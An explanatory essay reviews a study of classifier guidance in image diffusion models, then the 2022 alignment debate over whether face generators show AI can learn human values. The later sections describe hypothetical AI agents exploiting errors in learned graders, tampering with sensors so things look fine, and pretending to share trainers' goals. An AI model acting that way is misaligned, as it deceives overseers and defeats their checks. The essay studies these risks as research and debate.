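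For a realistic test, Lee and Lee chose 143 bird species that belong to 30 of ImageNet's broader bird classes. Classifier-free guidance steered each picture towards the broad class, and a bird classifier's gradient steered it towards the species. They measured accuracy as the share of pictures that a separate judge classifier assigned to the intended species. They generated 9,152 pictures at each setting.

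Ordinary FID compares the pictures with all of ImageNet, so it rises both when guidance damages the pictures and when it succeeds in narrowing the output to a few species. Lee and Lee therefore added a class-specific FID, which uses real bird photographs as the reference. If both distances rise, the pictures are probably getting worse.

The table shows selected strengths for four pretrained models. DiT and SiT work on a compressed version of the image, while PixelFlow and JiT-H work directly on pixels.

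| Model | Prediction target | Classifier strength | Accuracy | FID against ImageNet | Class-specific FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Noise | 0 | 14.1% | 5.5 | 42.8 |
| DiT | Noise | 0.1 | 26.7% | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| DiT | Noise | 0.5 | 29.6% | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| SiT | Velocity | 0 | 13.7% | 5.1 | 41.6 |
| SiT | Velocity | 1 | 26.6% | 8.2 | 34.7 |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | 2 | 20.1% | 11.7 | 36.2 |
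| PixelFlow | Velocity | 5 | 18.1% | 28.2 | 47.7 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 0 | 14.0% | 5.5 | 41.0 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 3 | 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 8 | 26.0% | 12.2 | 30.6 |

At about 26.6% accuracy, DiT and JiT-H score equally well on ordinary FID, but DiT's class-specific FID is 38.1 and JiT-H's is 32.9. About a third of that gap existed before any classifier guidance.

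Under strong guidance, accuracy ranks the wrong model higher. DiT reached 29.6%, against 26.0% for JiT-H, but its class-specific FID was 6 points worse. DiT's pictures of a species often repeated the same pose, framing and dark background. JiT-H's pictures had lost fine detail, and some smooth areas had broken into flat patches of colour, but their poses and settings still varied. Recall was consistent with this difference in variety, never rising above about 0.49 for DiT but reaching 0.59 for JiT-H. Precision alone would have ranked DiT higher.

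For the class-specific FID, Lee and Lee pooled all the generated pictures and compared them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 bird species, rather than comparing each species separately. A realistic picture of the wrong species could therefore still improve the result. The birds fill at least half of each photograph, so closer framing alone might also lower the FID.

### Realistic misses and unreal hits

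Lee and Lee distinguish two ways guidance can fail. In a graceful failure, the picture is realistic but misses its target, such as a convincing photograph of the wrong bird. In a catastrophic failure, the picture is distorted or collapses, and a classifier may accept it anyway. They prefer graceful failures because a user can try again, which does not help if the generator produces only damaged or nearly identical pictures.

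Trying again helps only if someone recognizes that the picture shows the wrong species. At an accuracy of 26%, a user would need about four attempts on average, and using the judge classifier to choose among them would optimize the output against the judge. A viewer who doesn't know birds can easily reject a distorted picture but may be misled by a realistic one of the wrong species.

Accuracy counts a distorted image as a success if the classifier accepts it, and counts a realistic image that misses the target class as an error. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods from 2022 to 2025 and found that 15 did not report precision and recall or any other measure designed to detect unrealistic images. At least nine of the 15 did report FID, but many of the surveyed papers computed it from only 1,000 to 2,048 images, which makes it unreliable. At least four papers had a high risk of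 circular evaluation, and two of those used the same network to guide the images and to evaluate them.

Lee and Lee also state that none of the 17 papers combined a sweep over guidance strength with a measure of realism, but their table lists two papers as having both.

### What the bird comparison leaves open

The four bird models differ in more than their prediction targets. DiT and SiT share an architecture and training data, so their comparison is fairly well controlled, but JiT-H has a different architecture and works directly on pixels. Lee and Lee acknowledge that no single comparison isolates the effect of the prediction target, and they rely on several comparisons with consistent results. For example, a small clean-image model with 131 million parameters reached a class-specific FID of 31.3, better than the 36.7 that DiT, with 675 million parameters, reached at its best.

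Earlier work had shown that retraining one large model in all three ways would give an unusable result, so they did not do it. With identical training on pixels, clean-image prediction reached an FID of 8.6, velocity prediction 96.5 and noise prediction 372.4. These results explain why there is no fully controlled comparison at ImageNet scale, but they are not a substitute for one.

The advantage of predicting clean images rather than velocity also depended on the task. Lee and Lee steered pictures towards the style of paintings and used another classifier to check whether the original subject was still recognizable. Strong guidance reduced the share of DiT's pictures with a recognizable subject from 89% to 1.5%. JiT-H, which predicts clean images, kept the subject recognizable more often than SiT, which predicts velocity, when the match to the style was loose and at the closest matches both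 models reached. At a moderately close match, SiT kept the subject recognizable in 85% of pictures and JiT-H in 80%.

The conclusions cover methods that follow a classifier's gradient through the estimated clean image, and all the images were 256 × 256 pixels. The results also limit the claim that JiT-H tolerates strong guidance, because its class-specific FID improved to 30.6 at a strength of 8 but worsened to 31.4 at 10.

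## The dispute over the most face-like image

In 2022, people who study the risks of advanced AI began to cite image generators as evidence about whether an AI system can learn what people value well enough to be trusted to act on it. Much of the argument concerned the image that a trained model would rate as most face-like, which nobody has found.

### Faces and human values

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems pose an existential risk. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so a system with values close to ours would still create a future worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky had supported this step with cases where a single value is missing. For example, a system that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent moment forever.

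Grace replied that this shows only what happens when somebody sets a component to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but models trained on photographs of faces don't leave out noses. She showed eight portraits from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of generated faces, without picking the best ones. The one gross failure she recalled was a face made of neon green goo. In her view, a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a model that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind.

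Her argument allows for imperfect learning. People's values differ, so a system whose values fell within the human range might do no worse than another person. The argument then depends on how large the remaining difference is, and more data should reduce it. She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

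Generators make some structural errors, such as the anatomical faults in the hands that Triaridis and colleagues tried to correct. These errors weaken the claim that trained models get the parts right, but they are consistent with her view that the size and frequency of errors matter more than their existence.

### The highest-scoring face

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, was not persuaded by typical samples. He wanted to know whether the image a model rates as most face-like would look human, and he implied that it would not.

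A commenter called cfoster0 objected that nobody uses face generators that way. The nearest equivalent for a generator would be the face at the densest point of the latent space, produced by setting all the latents to zero. The commenter posted the result from the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA, which was an ordinary human face.

That face doesn't meet Soares's challenge, because density doesn't measure how face-like a picture is, and nothing had searched for a high face score.

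Others thought Soares meant a discriminator. This Person Does Not Exist uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. One commenter predicted that the image the discriminator scored highest would look at least as strange as DeepDream's pictures. They also expected a generator to produce increasingly strange images if it kept training after the discriminator stopped, but they hadn't tested either prediction. Something like this second prediction has since happened with other fixed scorers, as in the HPSv2 training that *Pref-GRPO* describes.

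A GAN's discriminator is a poor measure of how face-like an image is, however. If r is the density of an image among real photographs and g its density among generated ones, an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of each gives it a probability of being real of

r / (r + g)

An ideal discriminator gives 0.5 to a typical face from a good generator, because such a face is equally likely in the real data and in the generator's output. It gives 0.999999 to a rare kind of face that the generator seldom produces, if that face is a million times as likely in the real data. The image it scores highest could therefore be an unusual but genuine face. A learned discriminator, however, has no training on images far from both the real and the generated ones.

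A classifier with a class for faces would be closer to what Soares had in mind, but researchers have mostly run such searches for animals and objects. Searches against ordinary classifiers usually produced static or repeated patterns, which supports him. Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable animals from an adversarially trained classifier, but they limited how far the search could go, so their pictures weren't the highest-scoring possible. When the score is a class probability, there may be no single highest-scoring image, because so many images tie near 1.

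### Searching for good plans or sampling them

The case for Soares's comparison can also be made without faces. A commenter posting as leogao argued that people want a system to learn a function that scores possible futures, so that the system can choose futures with high scores. The function must then stay accurate on the futures that a search for high scores finds, not only on typical ones. Writing an excellent essay likewise requires telling excellent essays from bad ones that look excellent. Being able to produce typical essays is not enough, and the most probable essay would be a single word. On this view, a good face generator shows that a model can learn a distribution, which is much easier than learning a score that stays accurate under search.

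Another commenter replied that a planner need not maximize the score alone. It could sample from the essays people write, conditional on the essay being good. A planner could combine a generative model of possible futures with a learned value function, much as guided diffusion combines an image model with a classifier. The commenter agreed that maximizing a discriminator alone gives bad images.

leogao accepted this description of guidance but pointed out that it still optimizes the score, with a restraint that keeps the result near the original distribution. A further comment supported the comparison with pictures: in planners based on diffusion, stronger guidance gives plans with higher predicted value that are also less realistic.

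*GLIDE* (2021) describes a text-to-image diffusion model that its developers steered either with CLIP, a separate scorer, or with classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate scorer. When they measured the results with a public CLIP model, the CLIP-guided images appeared to match their captions much better. The developers suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the measuring model, so they asked people to compare images in pairs, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. The ratings imply the following win rates, with ties counted as half a win.

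| Comparison | Judged more realistic | Judged a better match to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance against no guidance | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| Classifier-free guidance against no guidance | 73% | 78% |

These figures support both sides. People judged the pictures to be better when a learned scorer guided the sampling, so the gain did not come entirely from exploiting the scorer. But the automatic score was higher for the method that people liked less, even though each method ran at the strength that had done best with human judges.

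### Faces from a model trained without them

leogao's main objection was that the restraint trades quality for typicality. The trade costs little for faces, because faces are common in the training data. A very good future might look strange from today's point of view, and a planner restrained in this way would avoid it. And since no planner can model the world perfectly, the restraint would in practice apply to plans, and would rule out plans too unlike those people have tried before.

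The reply was that a planner would retrain on the results of its own plans and so gradually learn to do new things, since people manage to plan for unusual futures. But retraining would weaken the safeguard, because a plan that exploited an error in the value function would become part of the data that define what is normal.

leogao also made a prediction. If someone trained a diffusion model on all kinds of images except faces and then guided it towards faces with a classifier, getting good faces that weren't nightmarish would be very difficult or impossible.

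The distribution that guidance is meant to sample from, p(x) p(y|x)^w, may explain why. Suppose the classifier gives real faces a probability of 1 and face-like patterns in bark or clouds a probability of 0.5, and the diffusion model produces such patterns a million times as often as faces. At a guidance strength (w) of 1, the patterns still outnumber faces by 500,000 to one. At 10, the ratio is about 1,000 to one. The two become equally common only at a strength of about 20, where guidance also magnifies the classifier's other errors.

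The developers of the text-to-image model had already run a similar experiment. To make misuse harder, they trained a smaller version on images after removing those with people, violent objects and some hate symbols. In their tests, this model never produced a recognizable human by itself. *GLIDE* reports that when they guided it with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, it produced some face-like objects and some recognizable facial expressions. In an appendix comparison, the same CLIP model often gave more recognizable results when it guided a public ImageNet diffusion model, although the main text describes the quality as roughly equal.

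This loosely fits the prediction, but several other things could explain the poor faces. The filtered model had less training data, and it was also worse at drawing an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, which nobody had filtered out. The public CLIP model was not trained on noisy images, and such models usually need extra corrections to produce recognizable pictures. The filter may also have missed some pictures of people. The developers found none among the images it passed from a batch of 1,024, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would be 300,000 pictures in a training set of 100 million.

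However, guidance can reach somewhat beyond a generator's training classes. The image generator that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet in 2016 produced recognizable scenes when guided by a classifier of places. Scenes may be easier because they share many textures and shapes with ImageNet photographs. A cleaner test would be to train two generators of the same size on equally many images, one set with faces and one without, and guide both with the same noise-trained classifier.

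### Average errors and worst errors

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote a long response to Grace, accepted that small differences in values can be harmless, provided they are small everywhere. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s is the best outcome according to U and s′ the best according to U′, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s) − ε ≥ U(s) − 2ε

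If the learned values are off by at most ε, a perfect search on them therefore loses at most 2ε. For values from 0 to 1 and an error of at most 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02.

Training doesn't provide this guarantee. Suppose the learned values are exactly right for all outcomes except one in a million, which is worthless but gets a value of 2. The average error is only 0.000002, yet a search over all outcomes will choose the worthless one. Someone who draws 1,000 outcomes at random and takes the best would include such an outcome only about once in 1,000 attempts. Ordinary samples from a face generator show that typical errors are small, which is better evidence for someone who samples than for someone who searches.

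Jenner and Treutlein expected the rare large errors to involve tampering. A system trained on human approval might interfere with the cameras and sensors that people rely on, so that everything looked fine when it was not. Learning people's judgments perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because the judgments would be wrong. They also argued that sampling can't simply be extended to superhuman performance, since there are no examples of it to learn from. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a discriminator, but existing discriminators don't withstand that.

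Ronny Fernandez, who thought the argument about values was the strongest part of Grace's essay, raised a related objection in a recorded conversation with the forecaster Ege Erdil. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly by looking at it, but they can't judge every action by how well it serves their values. Erdil added that the stakes differ, because little is lost if a website shows one bad face in a million, and its developers can correct the model, while a single such error could be disastrous in a system whose decisions had unlimited consequences.

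Erdil was still less worried about AI than Grace, for his own reasons. In the wider debate since then, Soares and Yudkowsky have published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) have replied to it, treating it as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

### Agents that do not aim for a high grade

The alignment researcher Alex Turner agreed that learned scorers would fail under a strong search, but concluded that developers should stop designing agents that need such scorers. In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, he criticized designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If developers want diamonds and train the actor successfully, it will aim for plans that the grader predicts will yield many diamonds. A plan that misleads the grader serves that aim as well as one that yields diamonds.

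Turner expected the same failure with goals as simple as petting dogs, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe. If the complexity of human values caused the problem, simple goals should be much easier to grade safely. He therefore blamed the design, and applied the same criticism to agents that choose whichever possible plan a fixed function scores highest.

His main illustration compares two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first both study. As the second child becomes cleverer, he notices that his mother's liking for a gym teacher affects her judgment, so he spends more time near the teacher. Eventually he finds a string of meaningless symbols that his model of his mother rates at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no interest in the symbols,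 since writing them isn't hard work.

Turner described values as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of these influences and would still value candy after losing one. The influences steer the person's search for plans, but the person isn't searching for whatever would activate them most strongly. Turner also expected an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to avoid plans likely to deceive it, because a deceived agent would make fewer diamonds. Its values therefore wouldn't need to give the right answer for every conceivable plan.

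A GAN's discriminator shapes the generator during training, but the finished generator produces a face without using a score. Turner's objection likewise concerned what an agent aims for when it acts, and he did not object to using a grader in training.

### Whether a planner finds the errors anyway

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that Turner had described one way to fail without showing that the alternative avoids a similar one. He argued that any system that achieves difficult things must select strongly among plans, so something must make that selection favour good outcomes. For example, training might produce a child who values difficult challenges instead of hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Shah agreed that losing one influence among thousands would do little harm, but he was more concerned that trainers might reward the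 wrong thing by mistake. An agent rewarded for making pretty, transparent rocks might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

Shah also thought Turner demanded too much of graders. A grader only has to be good enough that the particular agent can't exploit it, and it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. He also doubted that an agent with its own values would avoid the search for errors. An agent that values diamonds might find a way to make them more cheaply with a few impurities, and then have to decide whether the result still counts as diamond. With enough factories, even a saving of 0.001% would be worth pursuing, so the agent would keep testing the limits of its concept of a diamond as it looked for efficiencies.

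Turner replied that such an agent would want to avoid errors, while an agent that aims for high grades would look for them. Shah thought this held only for agents that can reflect on whether their values are mistaken, and that reflection could also help a grader-based agent. Turner thought they both considered it hard to get good outcomes from an agent with its own values, and that they differed mainly on how much harder it would be with a grader.

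Best-of-n selection has no goals, but it can still find errors in a learned evaluator. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that selecting harder this way can lower true quality. An agent that truly wants diamonds and compares enormous numbers of plans would face a similar risk. Turner's answer depends on the agent considering few plans and generating them with methods that have worked before. The image experiments by Ma and colleagues offer some support for this, since a modest best-of-n search did little damage.

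Other commenters disagreed about what a trained planner would do. One described an agent with three networks that propose actions, predict their results and estimate the value of those results. The agent explores many sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, so its planning searches for inputs that the value network overrates. Suppose it finds an imitation that the value network scores as diamond. During training, people notice the error and correct the value network, but the correction may not reach the network that proposed the trick. The agent could therefore keep trying odd tricks, and it could find new errors when conditions change after training.

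The opposing commenter expected that habit to fade, because the agent would be rewarded steadily for making real diamonds but would gain nothing on balance from odd tricks. An agent that had learned to study geology would have little reason to start studying flaws in its own concept of a diamond. Neither commenter offered an experiment, and the answer probably depends on how training distributes corrections among the networks.

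### What pictures can show about goals

Pictures are good evidence about whether a model has learned a concept. Generated faces have noses, and when a search changes an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for an animal, people often see that animal. The evidence favours Grace on this point. Some participants said nobody should have been surprised, because the worry had always been that an AI system would understand human values but not care about them. Another recalled that before deep learning, many people did doubt that a system would learn such complicated values before it became dangerous.

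A face generator's pictures can't show whether a system would pursue a concept it has learned, because the generator doesn't choose actions to bring about more faces. Jenner and Treutlein noted that an AI system might know that it was departing from what people want, but that this knowledge would make no difference unless its developers had found a way to use it to direct the system's behaviour. Evidence would have to come from systems that act, including cases where pursuing the intended goal and getting a high evaluation require different actions.

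In image experiments, whether a search stays near known cases depends on the classifier, the source of the candidates and the strength of the search, so it can produce either an ordinary face or a strange one. Researchers can measure this because they have millions of real photographs for comparison, and because people can usually recognize a distorted face at a glance. A plan for something unprecedented has no comparable set of real examples, and its faults may not be visible until someone carries it out.
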